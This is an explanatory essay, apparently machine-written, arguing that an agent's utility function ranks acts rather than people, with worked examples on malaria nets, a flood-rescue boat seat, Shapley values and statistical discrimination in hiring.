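# Whether value judgements about groups of people follow from an agent's utility function

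## What does a utility function say about people?

Decision theory studies how an agent should combine its beliefs and preferences when it makes a choice. The agent is usually a person, but it can also be an organisation or a machine. The theory's main tool is the utility function, which gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Von Neumann and Morgenstern gave the utility function its modern form in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), while looking for an exact description of economic behaviour.

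Suppose a charity wants to prevent as many malaria deaths as it can, and finds that a van full of bed nets would prevent more deaths in a lowland district than in a highland one. Someone could easily go from this finding to saying that the highlanders count for less, and then to treating them that way. Whether the charity's utility function supports either inference depends on what the function contains, which is less than the word "utility" suggests.

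### How preferences become numbers

Most philosophers take preferring one thing to another to mean judging it more desirable or more worth choosing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses three holidays to show how such judgements can be turned into numbers. A traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. Any three numbers in the right order record this ranking, whether 1, 2 and 3 or 1, 2 and 900, but they don't show whether she thinks Bangkok is nearly as good as Cardiff or barely better than Amsterdam. We can find out by offering her a choice between a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery that sends her to either Cardiff or Amsterdam. If she is indifferent when the chance of Cardiff is three in four, then Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff. On a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, Bangkok is 0.75.

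This works only if her preferences among lotteries hang together. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms spell out what that takes:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent that likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, likes C at least as much as A.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good to the agent as B.
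- Independence: if the agent likes B at least as much as A, mixing the same chance of some third thing into both does not reverse that.

An agent whose preferences satisfy all four chooses as if it were maximising expected utility, which is the average utility of an act's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. In symbols,

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · U(o)

where a is an act, the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, P(o | a) is the probability of an outcome given the act, and U(o) is the utility of that outcome. Yudkowsky, in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, works through a small case. Someone's sister has pneumonia. Her living has utility 1 and her dying has utility 0. With penicillin she has a 90 per cent chance of living, without it 30 per cent. So giving the drug has an expected utility of 0.9 and withholding it 0.3.

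The axioms have critics. In an example from the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer a sure $2,400 to a gamble that offers a 33 per cent chance of $2,500, a 66 per cent chance of $2,400 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 33 per cent chance of $2,500 to a 34 per cent chance of $2,400. Each preference looks sensible, but together they violate Independence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Rivals to Expected Utility* (2022) counts this sort of risk-aversion among four major challenges, along with unbounded value, incommensurable goods and imprecise probabilities. It still seems fair to grant the axioms in the charity's case, because if the inference from "worse for my goal" to "worth less" fails for an agent whose preferences satisfy them, it is unlikely to succeed for one whose preferences don't.

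### Scale, zero and "negative utility"

An agent's preferences determine its utilities only up to a choice of scale and zero point. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number and adding the same constant to each doesn't change the agent's choices. The traveller's utilities of 0, 0.75 and 1 could therefore be written as 1, 4 and 5, just as the same temperatures can be given in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

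Suppose 100 people will die across the two districts without help. A van sent to the lowlands would have an 80 per cent chance of preventing ten deaths and otherwise prevent none. A van sent to the highlands would have a 50 per cent chance of preventing four and otherwise prevent none. If utility is the number of deaths prevented, the lowland trip has an expected utility of 8 and the highland trip 2. If utility is instead minus the number of deaths, the expected utilities are −92 and −98, and the charity makes the same choice by the same margin of 6.

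So "negative utility" has no meaning until someone names a baseline. The highland trip scores +2 compared with leaving the van in the garage and −6 compared with the lowland trip, and both figures are correct. A manager who says that helping the highlanders has negative utility is using the lowland trip as the baseline, perhaps without noticing, and a listener would be wrong to conclude that the nets would do harm. The ratio between differences in utility, however, is the same on every scale that fits the agent's preferences, as the philosopher John Broome explains in *Lessons from economics*. If one outcome beats another by twice as much as a third beats a fourth on one such scale, it does so on all of them.

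The same looseness prevents comparisons between one person's utilities and another's. Two travellers could have identical preferences over every holiday and every lottery, even if Cardiff would delight one and be merely the least bad option for the other. Any theory that adds up different people's welfare, with or without weights, therefore needs a common measure from another source.

### People as parts of outcomes

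A utility function takes outcomes as inputs. Yudkowsky makes this point by writing the theory as a programmer would, with a type for each kind of object. Outcomes have utility and actions have expected utility. Both are real numbers, but they are different quantities, just as wind speed and temperature are. His scheme doesn't assign utility to people. The charity's utility function includes a highlander only as part of the outcomes in which that person lives or dies.

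In the statistician Leonard Savage's theory, a utility function assigns a number to a whole situation, and an object in that situation has no fixed share of the number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility* gives the example of a woman who is planning an outing with friends and can afford either a bathing suit or a tennis racquet. "I have a bathing suit" does not count as an outcome, because the suit is worth more to her if her friends go to the beach than if they go to the tennis courts. "I bring a bathing suit to the beach" does count. A person in the situation also has no fixed share of the number, unless someone adds an assumption that gives them one.

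Yudkowsky uses his types to catch a mistake made by a philosopher who claims that people care only about their own states of mind. Told of a mother who dies pushing her son out of the path of a truck, the philosopher replies that she did it for the importance she attached to the decision. Yudkowsky calls this a "type error" because the philosopher began with what the mother wanted to happen and switched to how she rated an act. The charity's manager makes a similar mistake when he starts from 8 and 2, which are scores for two van trips, and then talks as though they were scores for two populations.

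The two kinds of score correspond to two kinds of value. Something has final value (Yudkowsky's "terminal" value) if it is valuable for its own sake, and instrumental value if it is valuable for what it brings about. The sister's life has final value for the person treating her. The penicillin has only instrumental value, which it would lose if that person came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia. So instrumental value can change with beliefs about facts while the utility function stays fixed. Yudkowsky treats it as a shortcut for planning that is useful while the usual regularities hold. For example, someone who wants to drive to the shop wants to get into the car, but will not tear off the door to do it.

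In the van example, suppose the charity learns that another agency has already handed out nets across the lowlands, so a second delivery would prevent no deaths there. The lowland trip drops from 8 to 0, and the highland trip now ranks first. The charity's goal hasn't changed, and neither has anyone's character or capacity for suffering, so the earlier ranking didn't measure anything intrinsic to the lowlanders.

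Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen argue in *A Distinction in Value* (1999) that things and persons can have final value themselves, and that a state of affairs involving them gets its value from theirs. They think the wish to reduce the value of things to the value of states comes largely from a mistaken belief that the right response to value must be to prefer it or promote it. If they are right, a complete ranking of outcomes may leave out the value of the people in them. Philosophers who hold that only states of affairs have value will disagree, but they too would need a reason to treat one agent's ranking of states, such as the charity's, as the correct one.

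### Two meanings of one word

People are tempted to read more into utility numbers largely because of the word "utility". In plain English it means usefulness. Jeremy Bentham narrowed it to a tendency to produce "benefit, advantage, pleasure, good, or happiness", as Broome (1991) recounts in *Utility*. Economists later used it for the value of any function that represents a person's preferences, and many also kept using it for a person's good. If utility means a person's good, a low number means that the person is badly off, whereas in the preference sense it means that the agent likes the outcome less. Broome thinks this double use has caused errors and that "utility" should never stand for a person's good.

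One such error concerns risk. Suppose a day is better for someone the more hours she spends on philosophy. If expected utility measures her good, one certain hour must be exactly as good for her as an even chance of two hours or none. Broome finds that implausible, since the certain hour may well be better. Kenneth Arrow observed in 1951 that if we replace von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities with their squares, we can describe the same behaviour as maximising the expected square root. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's scale is convenient, but that gives it no special ethical significance. John Harsanyi disagreed. He held that these utilities express the importance people attach to their needs and interests, and so have a legitimate place in ethics. Broome replies that Harsanyi mistook a technical term for ordinary English, though Broome thinks a better argument for Harsanyi's conclusion was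 available. The dispute matters little for the charity, because even if Harsanyi was right, the charity's utility function would show what is important to the charity.

The descriptive reading also applies in cases where nobody would expect utility to measure anyone's good. *Utility Engineering*, by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, fits utilities to language models' repeated choices between pairs of outcomes. These utilities summarise a pattern of choice. Several philosophers discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy deny that an agent really has a utility function just because it can be represented by one.

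A utility function can include hostility. Someone who hates highlanders assigns lower numbers to outcomes in which they flourish, and if his preferences are orderly, his function represents them. The function is evidence about him, and it would take an independent argument to make it evidence about the highlanders. A reader may instead take utilities to measure objective betterness, as Broome has proposed, in which case a lower number does mean a worse outcome. But nobody can write down that function without first settling which outcomes are better, so it cannot be used to prove that one outcome is better than another.

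An agent can have a utility function without being a utilitarian. *Modern utilitarianism*, by Broome, defines a utilitarian as someone who thinks that people ought always to act so as to produce as much good as possible. Expected utility theory does not require this. A miser can satisfy its axioms, and so can a parent who would die for their own child and ignore everyone else's. Someone who rejects utilitarianism on principle can usually satisfy them too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory points out that a description of an outcome may include how it came about, for instance that the agent lied. The charity could therefore assign a very low utility to any outcome in which it turned people away because of where they live. An absolute prohibition, such as one on killing an innocent person whatever else is at stake, is harder to accommodate because a rule that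 always takes priority violates Continuity. It is also unclear what such a rule would still permit, since very many acts carry some tiny chance of killing an innocent person.

### Four claims about the van

With these distinctions in hand, it is possible to take apart the charity's reasoning about the two districts. It runs together four claims:

1. Sending the van to the lowlands serves my goal better.
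2. The lowlanders affect my goal more than the highlanders do.
3. The highlanders are worth less.
4. I may treat the highlanders as worth less.

Only the claim about sending the van follows directly from the formula. The original probabilities and utilities give 8 for one option and 2 for the other, so a charity that denied the claim would be mistaken.

The claim that the lowlanders affect the goal more compares groups of people, whereas the formula compared acts. To support it, the charity has to work out what difference each group makes with everything else held fixed, and it can't do that by comparing two van trips. Even if the comparison comes out as expected, it is a goal-relative judgement, meaning a judgement that something is good or bad for a named goal. A charity that works against frostbite might rank the two districts the opposite way, and the two charities would not be disagreeing.

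They would disagree if each called the other's favoured group worth less. That judgement is unqualified, meaning that it names no goal, and the formula has no term for it. The malaria charity could define "worth less" as only "makes less difference to the number of malaria deaths we prevent". The claim that highlanders are worth less might then be true, but it would repeat the goal-relative judgement in more insulting words, and the charity could not use it as evidence about highlanders' worth.

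The charity's utility function also doesn't entitle it to treat the highlanders as worth less. For that, it would need a moral permission that left them with no just complaint. Expected utility ranks acts for an agent with given preferences, and the highest-ranked act can still be wrong. The charity also doesn't need any belief about the highlanders' worth to defend its choice of route. It has one van, and it may well be entitled to send it where it expects to prevent the most deaths, while holding that a highlander's life is worth as much as anyone's.

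## What must be added to a goal before it ranks groups of people?

The malaria charity has ranked two van trips, but to rank lowlanders and highlanders it needs either another value or more facts. It could stipulate the ranking by changing its goal, say by counting a lowlander's death as twice as bad as a highlander's. Or it could keep counting every death alike and derive the ranking from its beliefs about mosquitoes and nets, by working out that helping a lowlander reduces total deaths by more than helping a highlander. Either way it will announce that lowlanders come first for its purposes, and a listener can't tell from the announcement how the charity reached the ranking.

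### Stipulated and derived rankings

Suppose an agent cares only about how many people survive. Its utility function can be written as

U(o) = w₁·s₁(o) + w₂·s₂(o) + … + wₙ·sₙ(o)

where sₖ(o) is the number of members of group k who survive in outcome o, and wₖ is the weight the agent gives to each of them. The weights are a crude kind of welfare weight, since survival is the only benefit that counts here.

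If an agent's utility function gives groups different weights, group membership is itself a term in the function, and the ranking is a premise. The same benefit counts for less when it goes to a member of a group with a lower weight. The ranking doesn't depend on what the members do for other people, so no discovery about that could overturn it.

If every weight is 1, the utility function doesn't depend on which group a person belongs to. The agent can still rank groups, but the ranking must come from its beliefs about what members of each group would do, the options available to it, and the current situation.

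A derived ranking depends on beliefs about facts, as the value of the penicillin did, so evidence can settle some disagreements about it. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, Yudkowsky considers people who quarrel over a gun ban. Both sides may want less crime and disagree only about whether a ban would achieve it. Crime figures could settle that in principle, although he complains that in practice each side concludes that the other must be sociopaths. Similarly, a colleague at the charity who thinks that nets prevent more deaths in the highlands may change her mind when she sees the malaria figures, but one who counts each highlander as half has no reason to.

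We can test whether a ranking is derived or stipulated by supposing that the people to be helped would have no effect on anyone else, and that each would gain the same thing from the help, such as survival. A derived ranking then becomes a tie, while a stipulated one stays the same. The test also works for utility functions that never name a group. For example, an agency that counted survivors' future wages would still rank surgeons above cleaners under these conditions. Its belief that surgeons earn more is factual, but its decision to value survivors by their wages is a premise.

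### One seat in a boat

An invented case shows how a derived ranking arises. After a flood, an agency wants as many people as possible to survive, and it counts every survivor as 1. Its boat is leaving for a camp on high ground and has one seat left. Two nurses and a carpenter are waiting on a roof, and anyone who misses the boat will drown. The agency expects that the first nurse at the camp would save 1.0 further lives. A second nurse would save 0.2, because most of the urgent work would already be done. The first carpenter would save 0.6 by building shelters.

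What the agency needs to compare is each person's marginal contribution, which means the change in expected utility from adding one more person, given everything else as it stands. The term comes from the theory of cooperative games, which studies what groups of players can achieve together. Airiau, in *Cooperative Games Lecture 7*, defines it as

mcᵢ(C) = v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)

where C is the set of people already taking part, C ∪ {i} is the same set with person i added, and v is the value that each set produces. In a game, v usually stands for what the players can win. Here it stands for the agency's expected utility, so v(C) is the number of extra survivors it expects if the people in C reach the camp.

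Each person on the roof adds their own survival plus the further lives they would save. If no nurse is aboard yet, a nurse adds 1 + 1.0 = 2.0 and the carpenter adds 1 + 0.6 = 1.6, so the nurse gets the seat. If a nurse is already aboard, the next one adds only 1 + 0.2 = 1.2. The carpenter still adds 1.6, assuming that nursing neither helps nor hinders carpentry, and now gets the seat. Two nurses together would add 3.2, an average of 1.6 each, the same as the carpenter.

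So nurses rank above carpenters, below them or level with them, depending on whether the agency is filling the first place for a nurse, filling the second or taking an average. Whether an average justifies any judgement about a particular nurse is a separate question. All three rankings are correct, even though everyone's skills and the agency's goal stay the same. The case for giving health workers priority in an epidemic has the same form as the first nurse's 2.0, and it also depends on how many health workers are already well enough to work.

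Every figure includes 1 for the person's own survival, so the 1 cancels out of each comparison. The ranking therefore comes entirely from the further lives, not from any difference in how the agency counts the nurses and the carpenter themselves.

### Where a minus sign comes from

Now suppose the camp is short of food, and each extra person there causes 1.3 more deaths in expectation. The first nurse's contribution falls to 0.7, the carpenter's to 0.3, and the second nurse's to −0.1. Leaving the seat empty would serve the agency's goal slightly better than giving it to her.

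An official could report this as "additional nurses have negative value", and the arithmetic would be correct. But if f is the number of lives lost for each extra person the camp has to feed, the second nurse's contribution is 1.2 − f, which is negative only when f is above 1.2. A delivery of rice that brought f down to 0.5 would raise her contribution from −0.1 to 0.7 without any change in her. The negative value depends on the nurse, the camp and its food store together, and the food store is probably the easiest of these to change. An agency that treats the shortage as fixed may be unable to change it, or may not have checked whether the boat could also carry a few sacks of rice.

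The options also determine whether a ranking affects the decision. With three free seats and plenty of food, each person's contribution is positive and all three go to the camp. The agency could still rank them, but the ranking wouldn't change who goes.

A different decision can even reverse the ranking. Suppose the first nurse and the carpenter have both reached the camp, and before either starts work a helicopter offers to take one person to the mainland. Both would survive in either place. Sending the nurse away would lead to 1.0 more deaths at the camp, compared with 0.6 for the carpenter, so the carpenter gets the flight. People who rank high for usefulness therefore don't always benefit from it, since the nurse ranked first for the seat into the camp but ranks last for the seat out under the same goal and estimates.

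### A weight put in by hand

In the case with plenty of food and one nurse aboard, the carpenter should get the seat by 1.6 to 1.2. If an official now counts a carpenter's own life as 0.5 instead of 1, and none of the people whom the three might save at the camp is a carpenter, the carpenter's figure drops to 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 and nothing else changes. The second nurse then gets the seat. Any weight w below 0.6 would have the same result, since 0.6 + w would be less than 1.2.

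| Situation | Next nurse | Carpenter | Who gets the seat |
|---|---|---|---|
| No nurse aboard | 2.0 | 1.6 | nurse |
| One nurse aboard | 1.2 | 1.6 | carpenter |
| No nurse aboard, food short | 0.7 | 0.3 | nurse |
| One nurse aboard, food short | −0.1 | 0.3 | carpenter |
| One nurse aboard, carpenter's own life counted as 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 | nurse |

In the first four rows, the ranking changes with the facts about wounds, shelter and rice. The last row has the same facts as the second, and its ranking differs because the official changed a weight that represented no fact. He could still defend it, as he could the others, by saying that he had merely worked out what the utility function implied. But when everyone's effects on other people are removed, the nurse and the carpenter tie at 1 each if everyone counts equally. Under the official's weights, the nurse leads by 1 to 0.5 because of the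 difference between the weights he chose.

A derived ranking can also become a stipulated one without anyone deciding that it should. Yudkowsky warns that people who have found something useful for a purpose may begin to value it for its own sake, and keep pursuing it when it no longer serves that purpose. If the agency gave the first place to a nurse in several floods in a row, it might print "nurses before carpenters" in its manual. A new recruit could easily take this to mean that nurses are worth more than carpenters. Whenever a nurse was already aboard, following the rule would save 0.4 fewer lives in expectation.

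### Why no single number belongs to a group

The flood case shows several reasons why a group does not have one value that the agency could look up.

Contributions depend on order. The two nurses are equally skilled, but whichever goes first adds 2.0 and the other adds 1.2.

Individual contributions also do not add up to the group's total. If all three people reach the camp, the agency expects 4.8 extra survivors. The expected loss from removing each person while the other two still go is 1.2, 1.2 and 1.6, which adds up to 4.0. The expected gain from sending each person alone is 2.0, 2.0 and 1.6, which adds up to 5.6.

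When people need each other to achieve something, the differences they each make can add up to more than they achieve together. *Shapley values* (2019) gives the example of two donors, Alice and Bob, whose gifts together produce 15 units of good. Neither gift would have achieved anything without the other, so each donor can truthfully claim to have made a difference of 15, and the two claims add up to 30. If Alice and Bob had each backed a separate project, each would have made a difference of 10, for a total of 20. A donor who cares only about the size of their own difference will therefore prefer the joint project, even though it does less good.

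Adding up fails for a more general reason. As the philosopher G. E. Moore pointed out, the goodness of a whole need not equal the sum of the goodness of its parts. Two things may each be better than a third when considered separately, yet worse than it when combined. In *Consequentialize This*, Brown (2011) uses Moore's point to warn against scoring the parts of a world one by one.

The agency would run into a version of this if the boat had two free seats. Each nurse scores 2.0 alone and the carpenter scores 1.6, so a manager who chose by individual score would take both nurses and expect 3.2 survivors. One nurse and the carpenter would give 3.6, so the best pair isn't the two highest-ranked people. To find that pair, the manager would also need to know how each person's score changes depending on who takes the other seat.

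### What averaging over orders gives

Game theorists have a well-known way of turning these shifting contributions into one number per person. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes the value of a game to a player as that player's expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random. Line the players up in every possible order, note what each adds on arrival, and take the average. Weisstein, in *Shapley Value*, writes it as

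φᵢ(v) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of players and the sum runs over every set S of players that leaves out player i. The fraction with the factorials is the probability that exactly the people in S come before i in a random order.

The three people on the roof can arrive in six orders. Each nurse adds 2.0 expected survivors in the three orders where she arrives before the other nurse and 1.2 in the three where she arrives after, so she averages 1.6. The carpenter adds 1.6 in every order. Each person's share is therefore 1.6, and the shares add up to 4.8, the number of survivors the agency expects.

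Shapley values always add up to the total in this way, which is much of their appeal. Alice and Bob each get 7.5 for the joint project and 10 for the separate ones, so *Shapley values* recommends these shares to donors as a better guide than the difference each person makes individually. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value*, no other rule satisfies the three axioms Shapley started from. Shapley himself sums up his requirements as symmetry, efficiency and additivity. Roughly, a player's share doesn't depend on their name, the shares use up the whole total, and a player's share in two games added together is the sum of their shares in each.

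The agency's value for a nurse, 1.6, comes from a unique formula, but it also depends on several choices the agency had to make before applying the formula.

One choice is who counts as a player. If each nurse is a player, their rank depends on how many are on the roof. A lone nurse scores 2.0, which puts her above the carpenter, who scores 1.6. Two nurses score 1.6 each, level with the carpenter. Adding a third nurse who would save no further lives puts them all below the carpenter, because a nurse who arrives after two others adds only her own survival, and each nurse now averages (2.0 + 1.2 + 1.0) / 3 = 1.4. If the agency instead treats "the nurses" as a single player, the original two score 3.2 to the carpenter's 1.6, mainly because there are two of them.

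Another choice is to treat every order as equally likely. Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, calls the value an "a priori" evaluation of a player's prospects, which suits someone who doesn't yet know who is aboard, but the agency usually does know. If one nurse is already aboard, the orders in which the second nurse arrives before her are no longer possible, yet they still make up half of the second nurse's average. The second nurse and the carpenter both have a Shapley value of 1.6, but an agency that tossed a coin between them would save 0.2 fewer lives on average than one that gave the carpenter the seat.

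Statisticians face the same problem when they use Shapley values to divide a model's prediction among its input variables. According to *Rational Shapley Values* (2021), most algorithms for doing this treat the variables as independent, and so give weight to combinations that may be impossible.

The agency also chose to average, though it could have used other methods. Shapley imagines a market in which some traders own one right-hand glove each and others own one left-hand glove each. A pair sells for $1, and an odd glove is worth nothing. The Shapley value of a right glove's owner is about 89 cents when there are one right glove and eight left ones, but only a little over 1 cent when there are eight right gloves and one left one, even though the gloves themselves are identical. Under a competitive price system, traders on the side with too many gloves would get nothing, so whether a right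 glove in the second market is worth anything depends partly on the method chosen. In Shapley's model of a landlord and his peasants, the competitive wage equals what the last labourer adds at full production, which can be more or less than the labourer's Shapley value.

Finally, as Shapley acknowledges, using a single number for a coalition's worth assumes that its members measure utility on the same scale and can transfer it freely among themselves. The agency doesn't need this assumption because v is its own count of survivors. But averaging what people are worth *to each other* would require a common measure of welfare, which utility functions don't supply.

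Shapley values are a reasonable way to share credit or costs among people who have done something together. To decide who gets the seat in the boat, though, the agency only needs to know what each person would add now.

### How to get any ranking from some utility function

Any ranking of finitely many groups follows from some utility function. So when people defend a ranking by saying that it follows from their own utility function, they give it less support than it seems.

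Suppose an agent ranks n groups, with ties allowed, and its utility function is U(o) = w₁·s₁(o) + … + wₙ·sₙ(o). The lowest group has weight 1, the next lowest has weight 2, and so on, with tied groups sharing a weight. Saving one more member of group k, who would have no effect on anyone else, raises utility by exactly wₖ, whoever else survives. The agent therefore prefers saving a member of a higher group to saving a member of a lower one, and is indifferent between members of tied groups. Because it maximises the expected value of a fixed function, its preferences satisfy all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. The proof uses no facts about the groups, so it works for any ranking of them.

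It is just as easy to reverse the ranking by replacing every weight w with m + 1 − w, where m is the highest weight. So if one official says that his utility function ranks nurses above carpenters, another can produce one that ranks carpenters above nurses, and neither has made a mistake in logic.

Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a degree of belief, makes the point exact. Let R be the claim that the ranking is right in some sense that goes beyond the agent's preferences, and let E be the fact that some utility function implies the ranking. Then

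odds of R after learning E = odds of R before × P(E | R) / P(E | not R)

The proof shows that E is true for every ranking, right or wrong. Both probabilities are therefore 1, so the odds don't change.

Consistency rules out circular rankings. If an agent ranks nurses above carpenters, carpenters above cooks and cooks above nurses, no utility function fits its preferences, and a trader could charge it for going round in circles. But many other rankings are consistent. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* uses the example of pizza toppings, which have at least six consistent orderings. Any of these would keep a diner from paying to go in circles, and logic alone can't show that pineapple tastes better than mushroom. Nurses, carpenters and cooks can also be ranked in six ways without ties.

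AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* observes that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, because the agent could have a utility function that rates that history highest.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* describes a similar construction, the "Footian Procedure", named after Philippa Foot. It turns a moral theory into one that tells people to bring about the highest-ranked outcome, by ranking the outcomes of acts the original theory permits above the outcomes of acts it forbids. The new theory then agrees with the old one about every act, at least where the old theory's judgements have a structure that a ranking can reproduce. Critics such as Robert Nozick have called the results gimmicky. Some who use the procedure agree, because they want it only for a practical purpose, such as applying decision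 theory to cases of risk. They don't offer the constructed ranking as a reason to believe the theory, and an official who constructs a ranking of carpenters shouldn't offer it as a reason to believe the view it was built from.

An agent that gives everyone equal weight can also reach any ranking of groups, if it is free to choose its beliefs. It need only believe that a member of the lowest group would save one further life, a member of the next group two, and so on. Their marginal contributions will then follow the ranking it wanted. Unlike the weights, these beliefs can be false, and other people can check them.

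### What a goal fixed beforehand rules out

The best reply is that real agents don't get to choose a utility function after seeing the answer. If the flood agency announced last year that every survivor counts as 1, and its estimates of 0.2 and 0.6 further lives are on record, then with one nurse aboard the carpenter should get the seat. An official who would rather take the nurse can't derive that choice from the announced goal and the recorded estimates. The result may surprise or embarrass the agency. Different estimates could have produced a different answer, so the answer is informative about what the goal requires in these circumstances.

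This reply is right, and Brown makes it precise. He was answering the worry that if every moral theory could be recast as maximising some good, the advice to maximise the good would be empty. He lets "the good" mean whatever ought to be maximised, and proves that even on this broad definition, a theory fits a single complete ordering of outcomes only if it meets three conditions. It must give everyone the same verdict on the same options. It must always leave at least one option permissible. It must also satisfy what Brown calls Dominance: if x is right and y is wrong when both are available, y can't be right in any other situation where x is available.

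Brown uses an invented theory to show what Dominance excludes. The theory permits any option that yields at least 80 per cent as much well-being as the best one available. If the available worlds have 100, 80 and 120 units of well-being, the cut-off is 96, so the theory permits the worlds with 100 and 120 and forbids the one with 80. If a world with 60 units replaces the one with 120, the cut-off falls to 80. The world with 80 units is now permissible even though the world with 100 is still available, and no single ordering of worlds could produce both verdicts.

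A fixed goal constrains the flood agency in the same way. If giving the seat to the carpenter is right and giving it to the nurse is wrong, the agency can't switch to the nurse just because it learns that the seat could also stay empty.

Brown's result is compatible with the proof that any ranking of groups fits some utility function. He shows that some patterns of verdicts across situations can't come from a single ordering, but a ranking of groups is already an ordering, so it violates none of his conditions. His result constrains an agent only if it keeps the same utility function across situations rather than choosing a new one each time.

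The agency therefore has to settle what counts as an outcome, as well as announce the weights in advance. If "a world in which we put nurses first" can score higher than the same world without that detail, the official can again justify choosing the nurse. The model in *a simple toy coherence theorem* rules this out by placing value only on the state of the world at a final time, not on the steps along the way. An agency that cared only about who was alive at the end of the week would assign no extra value to having favoured nurses on Monday. It would still have to guard its estimates. An official who can't change the weights may be tempted to alter the carpenter's 0.6 instead, and the best protection is to have the estimate made by somebody who doesn't care who gets the seat.

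Fixing a goal early doesn't justify what is in it. Earnest consequentializers, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls them, accept that they owe a justification. They want a ranking of outcomes on which Abe shouldn't break a promise even to stop two other people from breaking theirs. They defend it by arguing that people have a special responsibility for their own conduct, a view many of their opponents share. A weight of 0.5 for carpenters would need the same kind of support, from a consideration that somebody could accept without already wanting carpenters to come second. An agency that published the 0.5 a year before the flood and always applied it would be consistent, but it would still have stipulated the ranking.

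## Does a fact about a group's average justify a judgement about its members?

The flood agency had an estimate for each person on the roof. More often, an agency has a group's average and must judge one member. Suppose the agency is hiring boat pilots for the next flood and tests every applicant. It knows from past seasons that lowland applicants have an average skill of 50 and highland applicants 46. Ruth, a highlander, scores 60. What may the agency infer about her from the highland average?

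### What an average adds to a test score

Phelps (1972), in *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism*, compares an employer who judges applicants by race or sex to a traveller in a strange town who makes it a rule never to eat at his hotel. He sometimes misses a good dinner, but the rule still maximises his expected utility if finding out about restaurants takes enough effort and the hotel's is the worse choice at least half the time. An employer who believes that black or female applicants are less qualified on average can reason the same way, using skin colour or sex in place of facts that would cost too much to collect. Economists call this statistical discrimination. Kenneth Arrow arrived at the theory independently and published his version in *The Theory of Discrimination* (1973).

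Phelps contrasted his employer, who derives a ranking of groups from beliefs about skill, with Gary Becker's, who has a distaste for working with certain people and stipulates a ranking. Economists have looked for one or both kinds of discrimination in labour, housing and credit markets, as Onuchic (2022) recounts in *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination*.

Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, write Phelps's model in a form that is easy to use:

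estimate = r × score + (1 − r) × group mean

Here r is the reliability of the test, meaning the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in skill and not from luck on the day. If skill and luck both follow normal distributions, this is the best estimate the agency can make from the score and the group. For two applicants who both score 60, one from each district, it gives these results:

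| Reliability of the test | Lowlander | Highlander | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 46 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 53 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 59 | 58.6 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 0 |

The gap is always (1 − r) × 4, so the district matters only to the extent that the test is unreliable. With a reliability of 0.5, Ruth would need a score of 64 to match a lowlander's 60. With 0.9, she would need about 60.4. The agency could raise the reliability from 0.5 to 0.9 by averaging nine tests of the original quality, provided their errors are independent. How heavily her district counts against her therefore depends on how much effort the agency puts into assessing her. Even with the less reliable test, its estimate for Ruth is 53, which is above the lowland average.

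Members of two groups with the same average can also get different estimates from the same score. Suppose both districts average 50, but the test has a reliability of 0.9 for lowlanders and only 0.5 for highlanders. A lowlander who scores 60 gets an estimate of 59, and a highlander gets 55. At a score of 40, the lowlander gets 41 and the highlander 45. Aigner and Cain mention that the American Scholastic Aptitude Test was a less reliable indicator of college grades for black students than for white ones. They don't count the different estimates as discrimination against a group, because each group's average pay would still match its average skill. A highlander who scores 60 would probably still object to being paid less than a lowlander with the same score, even though low-scoring highlanders are paid more.

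Sometimes a group's average is used in place of a measurement of the individual. When former American football players settled their claims against the National Football League over brain injuries, payment depended on how far a player's thinking had declined. Doctors estimated the decline by comparing his scores with a norm, and some used a lower norm for black players. Suppose the norm is 46 for black players and 50 for others, and payment requires a drop of 8. If a black player and a white player both score 40, their estimated losses are 6 and 10 points, so only the white player gets paid, although the black player may have started at 60. Starr (2023), in *Statistical Discrimination*, reports that some doctors apparently submitted race-adjusted scores on their own initiative, while others said they had been pressured to.

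### How far two groups overlap

Statements such as "lowlanders are better pilots" sound as though they were about lowlanders in general, but a difference in averages is compatible with an enormous overlap. Suppose that skill follows a normal distribution in each district with a standard deviation of 20, so that about two thirds of people lie within 20 points of their district's average. The difference of 4 points is then 0.2 standard deviations. If we pick one person at random from each district, the probability that the lowlander is more skilled is

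Φ(0.2 / √2) ≈ 0.56

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a number. Someone who always bet on the lowlander would lose 44 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for someone who tossed a coin. About 42 per cent of highlanders are more skilled than the average lowlander. If the districts are the same size, district accounts for about 1 per cent of the variation in skill among all applicants.

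A small difference in averages matters more at the extremes. If the agency wants only pilots with a skill above 90, about 2.3 per cent of lowlanders qualify and 1.4 per cent of highlanders. If the districts were the same size, lowlanders would outnumber highlanders on the list by about five to three. The difference is real, so an official who expected equal numbers would be wrong to suspect the selectors. But every highlander on the list has a skill above 90, so the proportions are no reason to doubt any of them.

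### Which group?

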